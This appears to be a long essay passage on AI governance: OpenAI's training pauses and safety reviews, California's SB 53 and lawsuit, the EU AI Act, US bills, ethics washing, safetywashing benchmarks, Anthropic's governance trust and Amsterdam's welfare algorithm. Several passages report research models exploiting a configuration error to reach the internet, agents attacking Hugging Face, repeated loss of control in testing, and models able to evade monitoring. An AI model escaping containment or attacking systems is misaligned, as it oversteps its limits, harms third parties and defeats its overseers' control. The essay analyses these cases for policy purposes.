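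The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, came in response to an incident rather than a test score. OpenAI's monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI set out guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers document the safety of each reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

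*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that under the same guidelines several senior managers should review the safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Giving several people a veto makes it more likely that somebody will stop a dangerous run. If three reviewers judged independently and each had an even chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one would notice it seven times out of eight. But executives who read the same document and work for the same company are hardly independent, so the real gain is smaller.

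OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, extends the reviews throughout a model's life. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

1. In research, the model trains without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of models try to break through the barriers around it. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output also stops if that system fails.
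2. Before employees use the model with the internet and company systems, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.
3. Before public release, the company runs more tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outsiders test the most capable models too.

A rule that applied only at release would have come too late for Hugging Face, so the attention to earlier stages is an improvement.

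Anthropic has moved away from automatic pauses. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. In February 2026 the company replaced this with regular risk reports and a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position in August that its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report. Such a report can take account of far more evidence than a threshold can. But the people who write it also decide what it concludes, whereas a model can cross a threshold even when managers don't want it to.

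OpenAI has loosened its promises too. In April 2025 it allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and it stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* again covers harmful manipulation, presumably because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists it, although OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory".

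Few people are in a position to object to such changes. OpenAI's lawyers oversee revisions of the framework, and material ones go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI publishes a list of the changes, with reasons, within 30 days after they take effect. Employees can propose that the company disclose an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the internal Safety Advisory Group decides. The most promising change is a recent one, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Four outside research groups will evaluate models and monitoring from inside the company, under rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. Subject to those rules, they can tell the public what they find, but this doesn't give them the power to stop a training run.

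### What a court could enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, though the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that most of the duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer in that group. The penalty gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because precise promises are easier to break.

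Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that California requires developers to make these disclosures public, whereas the EU's AI Act requires similar disclosures to regulators. However, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers removed assessments of models in internal use from public disclosure, so developers send the state a confidential summary. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

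The law had an early test in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments in releasing a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company denied this. The attack on Hugging Face in July was a much bigger test, but state officials said it had not triggered the law, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The broadcaster KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its models escaped.

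California sued OpenAI in November anyway, using older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face, and that the company had failed to follow its own policies. It also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to have safeguards that were not good enough. These are one side's allegations, but the case shows that a company can be sued over a voluntary promise that no AI law required it to make.

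Getting the evidence is harder. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If an attorney general struggles to learn what happened, the maintainer of software that an agent attacked has little chance of finding out.

European regulators have stronger powers over the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of these models to test them, reduce "systemic" risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever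 is higher. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. These duties are binding, though providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary code of practice.

The Act's other main duties concern "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. As a result, Europe's rules about catastrophe were in force by December 2026, but most of the Act's protection for job applicants and benefit claimants was not.

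### A right to comment or a right to stop?

A fundamental-rights impact assessment is the closest thing in the AI Act to Mühlhoff's questions. Before first using a high-risk system, an organisation will have to describe who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys hiring software is exempt. The organisation carries out the assessment itself and sends the result to a regulator, and a bad result does not automatically oblige it to give up the system. The Act's preamble encourages organisations to involve representatives of affected groups, but its articles do not require this.

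Several other rules give people more to work with.

| Rule | What affected people can do | Can they stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to explanation (AI Act) | Ask what part a high-risk system played in a decision that harmed them | No |
| Right to contest automated decisions (EU data protection law) | Put their side and have a person reconsider | No, but they may reverse the decision |
| Duty to inform workers (AI Act) | Learn about the system before the employer starts using it | No |
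| Co-determination (German employment law) | Negotiate through an elected works council | Often, if the system can monitor staff |
| Lawsuit | Argue that the system is unlawful | Yes, if they win |

An explanation helps one person at a time. A mother who learns that software marked her down for a gap in employment cannot tell from this that it did the same to thousands of other mothers. An audit of group outcomes could reveal the pattern but would not give her a way to challenge her own rejection, so she needs both the explanation and the audit.

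The right to contest a decision covers only decisions made solely by a machine, which tempts organisations to add a person who approves whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court narrowed this loophole in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. The council therefore has no absolute veto, but the employer has to bargain with it. Job applicants, however, are not yet employees and have no elected council to represent them.

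In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal records to find possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. The case, brought by civil rights groups, a trade union and others, ended the whole system, which individual appeals could hardly have done. But the ruling came six years after the law that authorised SyRI, and few claimants could have paid for such a case themselves.

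A newer EU directive on platform work makes the company itself responsible for stopping a system. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it. A delivery company may not let software alone dismiss a courier, and if its regular review finds a high risk of discrimination, it must act, and stop using the software if necessary. The courier still depends on the company to review the software honestly. Under all these rules except co-determination, the people affected either go to court or wait for somebody else to stop the system.

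### What Congress might let a government block

The United States has no comparable federal law, but members of Congress had proposed three serious bills by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

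| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block a model's release, limit how fast capabilities grow, and require human oversight of development |

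The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three that would reach far into the research stage. Hashim and colleagues think its limits on growth and its requirements for human oversight would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help a company in Hugging Face's position. All three concern the most advanced models, so they would do little for someone rejected by an ordinary hiring program.

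These proposals have support from people who disagree about what matters most. In September, organisations concerned with catastrophe, such as the Future of Life Institute, signed a letter to the Senate with consumer and civic groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also signed the letter, which asks for binding standards set by government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. Stix and Maas recommend this kind of agreement, in which groups support the same policies without sharing the same underlying principles.

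Power-focused critics have reason to scrutinize who would hold the new authority. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release, and could use that power to punish a company that had annoyed the president. Lazar's "how" question applies to governments too, so a decision to block a model should come with reasons and a right of appeal in court. The appeal would have to be quick, or a mistaken order could ruin a company before anyone corrected it.

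A legal power to block is also of little use without people who can tell when to use it. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on an earlier proposal for tests before release, observing that such a requirement would bind only as far as the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. New York's experience with hiring audits supports that warning.

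### Measurement, delay and cost

Nobody has a good measurement on which to base a threshold for some dangers. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. The top tier covers models so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether they are evading human control, so testing might fail to identify a model that had reached it.

The best reply is to require the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, and to treat doubt as a reason for stronger safeguards. OpenAI already does this in some cases, and a regulator could make it compulsory. That would sometimes delay a harmless model, which is acceptable if the danger is grave enough. Other useful rules don't depend on measuring a model's ability. A developer can keep experimental models off the internet, report every escape, and halt training when monitoring fails, whatever the model's test scores. Judges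 don't always need a numerical measure to apply rights either. Those in The Hague had no scale for privacy, but they could still compare the intrusion with the reasons for it.

Rules also fall behind the systems they govern. SB 53 had been in force for about half a year when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its definition was already wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a state department can recommend new definitions of key terms, but only the legislature can adopt them. Earlier drafts of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definitions. The federal bills could also be slow to take effect. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law on January 1, 2027, most of its measures would not apply until July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

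Lawmakers can reduce some of this delay by setting the goal in law and leaving the tests to people who can revise them. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases supporting an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argued that a competitive market of independent verifiers would adapt better than fixed rules. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, competition could also encourage leniency, because lenient verifiers would attract more customers. Having the government assign verifiers to developers would remove much of that incentive.

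Finally, large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this will make it harder for newcomers to build frontier models. When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against, an expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might also hold back competitors.

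Exempting small companies answers much of this objection, and SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold from most of its duties. Monitoring that takes a fifth of the computing is proportionally the same burden for every developer, but a team of lawyers takes a much larger share of a small developer's budget. Governments could reduce such fixed costs with standard forms and free testing. But a revenue-based exemption becomes risky if a small company learns to train a dangerous model cheaply. It also makes little sense for hiring software, because a rejected applicant loses the same job whatever the vendor's size.

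## Do companies absorb the ethics meant to restrain them?

Many AI companies promise more than the law requires and employ people to keep those promises. Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to improve a company's reputation without letting them constrain its decisions. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, found that published definitions all combine a public show of commitment with an intention or behaviour that falls short of it. Their own definition relies on behaviour alone, because outsiders can observe what a company does but not what it intends. Under this definition, a company that promises nothing is not ethics washing, however badly it behaves.

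A company's ethics work can fail to restrain it even when nobody lies. Its ethics staff may mean every word they publish while product managers ignore them. The technologist Robin Berjon uses "ethicswishing" for the belief that people who are committed to ethics and understand technology are therefore well equipped for the job. Penalties for false statements may deter a company that deceives the public, but they do little for a sincere team that lacks the authority it needs.

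Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that critics of such companies can end up dismissing ethics altogether. They equate ethics with ethics boards and self-regulation, so when a board turns out to be a sham, moral philosophy seems to be one too. But calling a board a sham is a moral judgement, which requires some standard. Tafani comes close to this dismissal in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, arguing that, without artificial general intelligence, work on fairness and value alignment can only be "cargo cult ethics and ethics washing". Amsterdam's welfare program is a counterexample, since the city abandoned it after measuring whom it wrongly flagged.

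### Telling a serious office from a symbolic one

Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises ethical values but does not change what the organisation does. To identify one, they borrow a 1971 theory of power within organisations, under which a department has power if it meets each of three conditions at least to some degree. They illustrate the problem with the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles.

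| Condition | What to ask | ATEAC |
|---|---|---|
| It copes with uncertainty for others | Does it influence decisions whose effects are hard to predict? | It could advise on subjects such as facial recognition, but Google's developers were free to ignore it |
| It is hard to replace | Does it have expertise that the company cannot easily get elsewhere? | Its members were unpaid outsiders, and Google could have found other advisers |
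| It is central | Is its work tied to other departments' work, and would closing it quickly disrupt the company? | It would have met four times a year, and Google closed it after nine days with no visible disruption |

Google closed the council because people inside and outside the company objected to its membership, so the table's assessment is based on the council's design, not on what it did. Even so, a council with those powers probably couldn't have stopped a product.

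Biddle and colleagues suggest more practical questions for an ethics office that has had time to work. Can it refuse to approve a project, and has it ever done so? Do other departments obey it? How many staff does it have compared with the number of developers, and may former employees criticise the company? They argue that a company which advertises its ethics office takes on a duty to answer these questions, so refusing to answer is some evidence of ethics washing. It isn't proof, since lawyers may have told a company facing a lawsuit to say nothing.

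The condition of centrality is hard for an ethics office to meet. If the office's main effect is to delay risky launches, closing it would speed up the company's work and cause disruption only if somebody else made trouble about it. Biddle and colleagues accept this, and say that trouble could come from customers, campaigners, governments, and powerful insiders such as investors or hard-to-replace staff. An office's power therefore depends heavily on pressure from outside it. Even a powerful office may fail to be ethical, because it may have too few staff, apply its rules only when convenient, or help managers conceal misconduct.

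### The people who own ethics

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people, most of whom had some responsibility for ethics at large technology companies with offices in California. Three beliefs shaped their work: that the industry's talented people can handle any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market limits what a company can afford to do. Metcalf and colleagues argue that ethics staff who work within these beliefs can seldom challenge them, though the researchers do not doubt the staff's motives.

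They also noticed that companies learn from each other's public scandals but rarely talk about products they chose not to launch. As a result, the public record probably makes ethics staff look less effective than they are. Companies can also claim private successes that nobody can check.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The ethics workers' colleagues were generally friendly, but the ethics workers had no authority to require changes and had to rely on persuasion. Product managers had launch dates to meet, and companies rewarded staff for measurable results such as revenue and user numbers, while the benefits of an ethical change were hard to measure.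 Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on.

Some interventions succeeded, especially when a team asked for advice early in a product's design. One worker avoided the word "fairness" and offered to help teams make a better product. This tactic is sensible, but it can work only when the ethical choice also makes the product better. When it didn't, workers who objected bore the risk themselves. One man left his job because he expected to become a whistleblower with nobody to protect him.

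More recent evidence is similar. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviewed 161 studies from six years and found that practitioners still lacked training, consistent support and tools suited to their daily work. Deng and Balayn both work for Microsoft, so they have little reason to exaggerate the industry's failings. An interviewee in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) described getting tired of raising fairness when "every meeting ends with KPIs [performance targets] and deadlines".

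People who work on catastrophic risk have made the same complaint. TIME reported that Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the criticism. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026). The closure alone does not show that the work stopped, since OpenAI could have moved it elsewhere in the company.

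### What OpenAI writes about

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website, and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They counted words belonging to 75 concepts, used software to group related phrases, and read the passages that mentioned ethics. The table gives some of their yearly counts for the website.

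| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles, or 3.8%, used any form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance chief, and the word was part of his previous job title at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The word was more common in research publications, appearing in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used it most had authors from outside OpenAI.

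The counts have limitations, though none could account for a gap of nearly a hundred to one. The yearly figures for "ethics" add up to 16, the number of articles that used the word, although five of them used it more than once. The row must therefore count articles or leave out some forms of the word. The totals also depend on how much OpenAI published each year. Some words have several meanings, too. "Policy" was very common in 2017 because in reinforcement learning it means the rule by which a system chooses its actions.

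Wilfley and colleagues conclude that their results reveal significant ethics washing, but a word count can't establish that. OpenAI can discuss bias or privacy without using the word "ethics", and a company that seldom claims to be ethical is hardly using that claim to improve its reputation. OpenAI advertises safety, so the test for washing is whether its conduct matches those claims. California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face raises that question. The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that OpenAI frames its responsibilities in terms that favour technical staff over social scientists and affected communities.

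A change of vocabulary may not change the rules, either. Deepak P. argues that enthusiasm for AI safety shifted the EU's attention from the safety of people to the safety of AI, based on a comparison of a 2021 draft of the AI Act with a December 2023 press release. But the Act as passed is still meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, as a passage quoted by Biddle and colleagues states.

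### How companies can absorb each approach

A warning that a product might end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. In October 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had listed the end of humanity among the risk factors in its filing to sell shares to the public. Companies list risks partly because investors may sue over those they leave out. The same warning can also impress customers and express what the company's managers believe, so showing that Anthropic benefits from it does not establish why Anthropic wrote it.

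What a company gives up is better evidence of whether ethics restrains it. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and the delay did attract publicity while OpenAI gave up little. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is stronger evidence of constraint, because the company could have gained publicity from a warning alone.

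Compliance goes wrong when companies complete a document instead of making a decision. Metcalf and colleagues fear that checklists and software packages offer an "illusion of completion", as if the company had finished with ethics. Ali and colleagues heard from a worker who recommended fairness tools to engineers and was asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. No law or theory supplied the answer. An engineer who is given a number can stop thinking about whether the system is fair.

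Yet a written rule can stop a product if someone has the power to enforce it. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month, then restored it after adding an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data in training. The remedy included paperwork, but the order had forced OpenAI to choose between changing the product and losing the Italian market.

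Companies can absorb the language of justice most easily by turning it into consultation. Google said that ATEAC would provide "diverse perspectives", which the company's developers could then have disregarded. *Beyond the Algorithm* describes women and members of racial minorities inside companies who felt extra strain because they had to represent inclusive views in otherwise uniform teams. A manager can truthfully report having consulted these employees even if nothing changes.

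Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from requiring them to use AI. Studios must also tell writers when material they are given was generated by AI. The writers had a union and could stop production. Their success would be hard to copy for groups without those advantages, such as rejected job applicants.

### Does a safety score measure safety?

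Safetywashing means presenting work that mainly improves capabilities or reputation as progress on safety. It can happen without dishonesty if the tests don't distinguish safety from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024), from the Center for AI Safety, compared dozens of chat models on common safety benchmarks and found that scores on many of them rose closely with general capability and with the computing power used in training.

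For example, suppose that among existing models a gain of ten points on general tests usually comes with a gain of eight on a safety test. A developer then releases a model that scores ten points higher on both. Eight of the ten safety points would be expected from the gain in capability, so only the other two suggest that the developer's safety work added something.

The eight points may still be a real benefit, since a model that understands instructions better can make fewer dangerous mistakes. But they would have come anyway, so a donor who paid for safety research got little for the money. More capable models can also do more damage, which the safety test may not measure. *Safetywashing* adds that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since a test that gave random scores would have no correlation at all.

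A later study, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), examined AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, and found capability and safety only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' weaknesses by more than general progress would predict, so safety research can have an effect of its own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a correlation between capability and safety of −0.44 in its original group of models and +0.07 among models from 2026. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a relationship found in one generation of models will hold in the next.

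Safety tests have multiplied faster than agreement on how to use them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and finds that the same name can refer to measures calculated in different ways. With so many to choose from, a company can usually find one on which its model does well. Outsiders have also had less information to check the results against. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over two editions.

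### Who pays for ethics, and who lobbies

Companies also fund the academics who might criticise them. Parviainen lists several examples in *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*. Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, mostly for technical research but partly for work on AI ethics. In 2019 Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness. In 2023 a company could pay $75,000 to have its logo displayed and its name read out at the FAccT conference.

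Parviainen describes the result as a "virtue economy", a term from earlier work by Thao Phan and colleagues, in which companies buy respectability from universities. The researchers need not be corrupt. They may stay independent and use the money to criticise the industry, and that independence is part of why the sponsor values the association. The likelier problem is that a sponsor can choose to support people who already want to study how to make a hiring program fairer, rather than people who want to study whether employers should use one. The field could then neglect the questions its sponsors liked least even if every researcher were honest. The sums Parviainen reports show that companies had this opportunity, but not how far they used it. Finding out would require comparing the subjects that funded and unfunded researchers chose.

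The lobbying record is mixed too. Schneier on Security observed in 2023 that Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg were asking for regulation that would be expensive to follow and would probably protect leading companies from start-ups. Yet large American companies were also asking Europe to exempt general-purpose AI from its strictest rules. OpenAI may have later reversed its position on California's SB 53 because it changed its mind, because it saw an advantage over competitors, or both.

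People sometimes state their motives. Metcalf and colleagues routinely heard speakers at ethics events in Silicon Valley describe self-regulation as a way to hold off government regulation. Without that kind of evidence, lawmakers do better to judge a proposed rule on its merits. A rule that prevents serious harm is worth having even if a large company gains from it, but the gain is a good reason to look for a version that prevents the same harm without burdening smaller competitors.

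### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers?

A company could also try to make its ethics binding by changing who controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may put its mission of AI safety ahead of profit without investors suing them for it, but they don't have to.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make that choice more likely. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and a majority later. Anthropic's October 2026 filing kept the trust's majority and added a special share for the founders. The details below come from *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

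| Who | What they control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | For one of those four, a board committee can refuse the trust's choice, or a dismissal without cause, and let employees vote on it |
| The seven founders | 50.1% of shareholders' votes on almost everything else, which lets them elect the other three directors | Most of them must agree, and their control ends if fewer than three remain in their holding company for 90 days |
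| Public shareholders | The remaining votes | The founders can outvote them |

In June an article by Gioino (2026) was headlined *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. The founders' share largely removes the danger of an investor veto, but it gives more power to seven people whose fortunes depend on the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would weaken their financial interest in putting growth ahead of safety. In November Fortune described the pledge as "voluntary, revocable".

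The trust has far more power than ATEAC did. Its trustees can replace most of the board, and they are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly. But they do not make the company's decisions themselves, so they could not order a halt to a training run that worried them. They would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which might take longer than the run.

OpenAI's history shows that formal power can also fail when somebody uses it. In November 2023 its non-profit board dismissed Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Wilfley and colleagues take this as evidence that governance which gives way to pressure is unsound. The episode does not show whether the board was right to dismiss him. Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat from employees, who would also decide any disputed vote on the designated director.

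A power-focused critic would object that the trustees choose their own successors, and that neither Claude's users nor the people its agents might harm have any say. The trust's authority has no end date, but it can be amended, so its durability depends largely on who may amend it and by what majority. The trust agreement was not public when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the arrangement in early October, before the filing.

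## How would each approach judge the same decision?

Ethics staff often lack the authority to stop a product, but organizations have dropped a few products because of test results. In November 2023, Amsterdam gave up its welfare program, Smart Check. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to launch in October. In both cases, decision-makers had incomplete evidence, and the three approaches would have led them to ask different questions.

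### What happened in Amsterdam

Dutch officials had a recent disaster to learn from. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning program that the tax authorities adopted in 2013 to flag childcare benefit claims that were supposedly more likely to be wrong. Over six years, officials falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations pushed some families into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021.

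In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to do the first screening of welfare applications. When a caseworker found an application suspicious, investigators could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced, and the applicant might wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted investigators to trouble fewer people and find more real errors. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, explains how the city gave the newsroom unusual access to the project. The full story, written with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

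The city did almost everything advocates of responsible AI recommend. The program used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Its developers also tried to avoid postcodes and other facts that can indirectly reveal ethnicity, and they chose a type of model whose workings people can follow. Officials assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted academics and the firm Deloitte, and listed the program in a public register.

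The people the program would screen were harder to convince. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to stop using their age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that the program was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

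### What the bias tests found

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' prejudices. To test for this, the city had to decide what a fair program would do. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results on four possible measures of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
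|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among applicants with nothing to investigate, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among flagged applicants, share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch nationals fared worse on the first three measures, and Dutch nationals fared worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted wrongful investigations to affect every group equally.

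That choice protected people less than it seems to. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch nationals and 40% of the others had nothing worth investigating. If the city had reduced the second measure to 13.7% for both groups, a blameless applicant without Dutch nationality would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch national.

The developers then retrained the model on reweighted data. Among past applicants whose cases had deserved investigation, they reduced the weight of those with non-Western nationalities and increased the weight of those with Western nationalities. They did the reverse for applicants with nothing to investigate. Retraining almost closed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but it widened the gap on the fourth measure and made the program less fair to full-time parents.

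In the 2023 pilot, the program screened nearly 1,600 real applications. The next table shows which applicants the caseworkers and each version of the program wrongly flagged more often.

| | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch nationals |
| First version, in tests | Men, by 14% | Other nationals, by about 30% |
| Reweighted version, in tests | Still men | Roughly equal |
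| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch nationals |

The program also flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved attention. Lighthouse Reports thinks the score needed for a flag was probably too low, which would have been easy to fix, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project that November. The team had wanted about another year to improve it, but he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a program with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers and has not yet corrected the bias it measured in their decisions.

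### Three judgements of Smart Check

Someone taking the power-focused approach would have sided with the Participation Council in 2022. Applicants depend on the city for money to live on, and nobody had shown them what they would gain from the program. They complained about rising prices, constant paperwork and officials who distrusted them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build a program to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

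The council's argument about proportion has some merit. Caseworkers flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports. If only 3% commit fraud, a group that size would contain more honest people than fraudsters, even if screening caught every fraudster. But investigators also look for mistakes, and finding one early can save someone from having to repay benefits later.

Stopping in 2022 would have spared the applicants whom the pilot wrongly flagged, but it would also have left the caseworkers' habits unchanged. The council already believed that caseworkers discriminated, but Smart Check's developers measured the discrimination. If the pilot had gone as the city hoped, investigators would have bothered fewer innocent people, so refusing the program would have harmed people too. An objection based on fundamental rights applies even when the results are good. That is a strength if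 the program violates a right, but some applicants might have preferred a lower chance of investigation.

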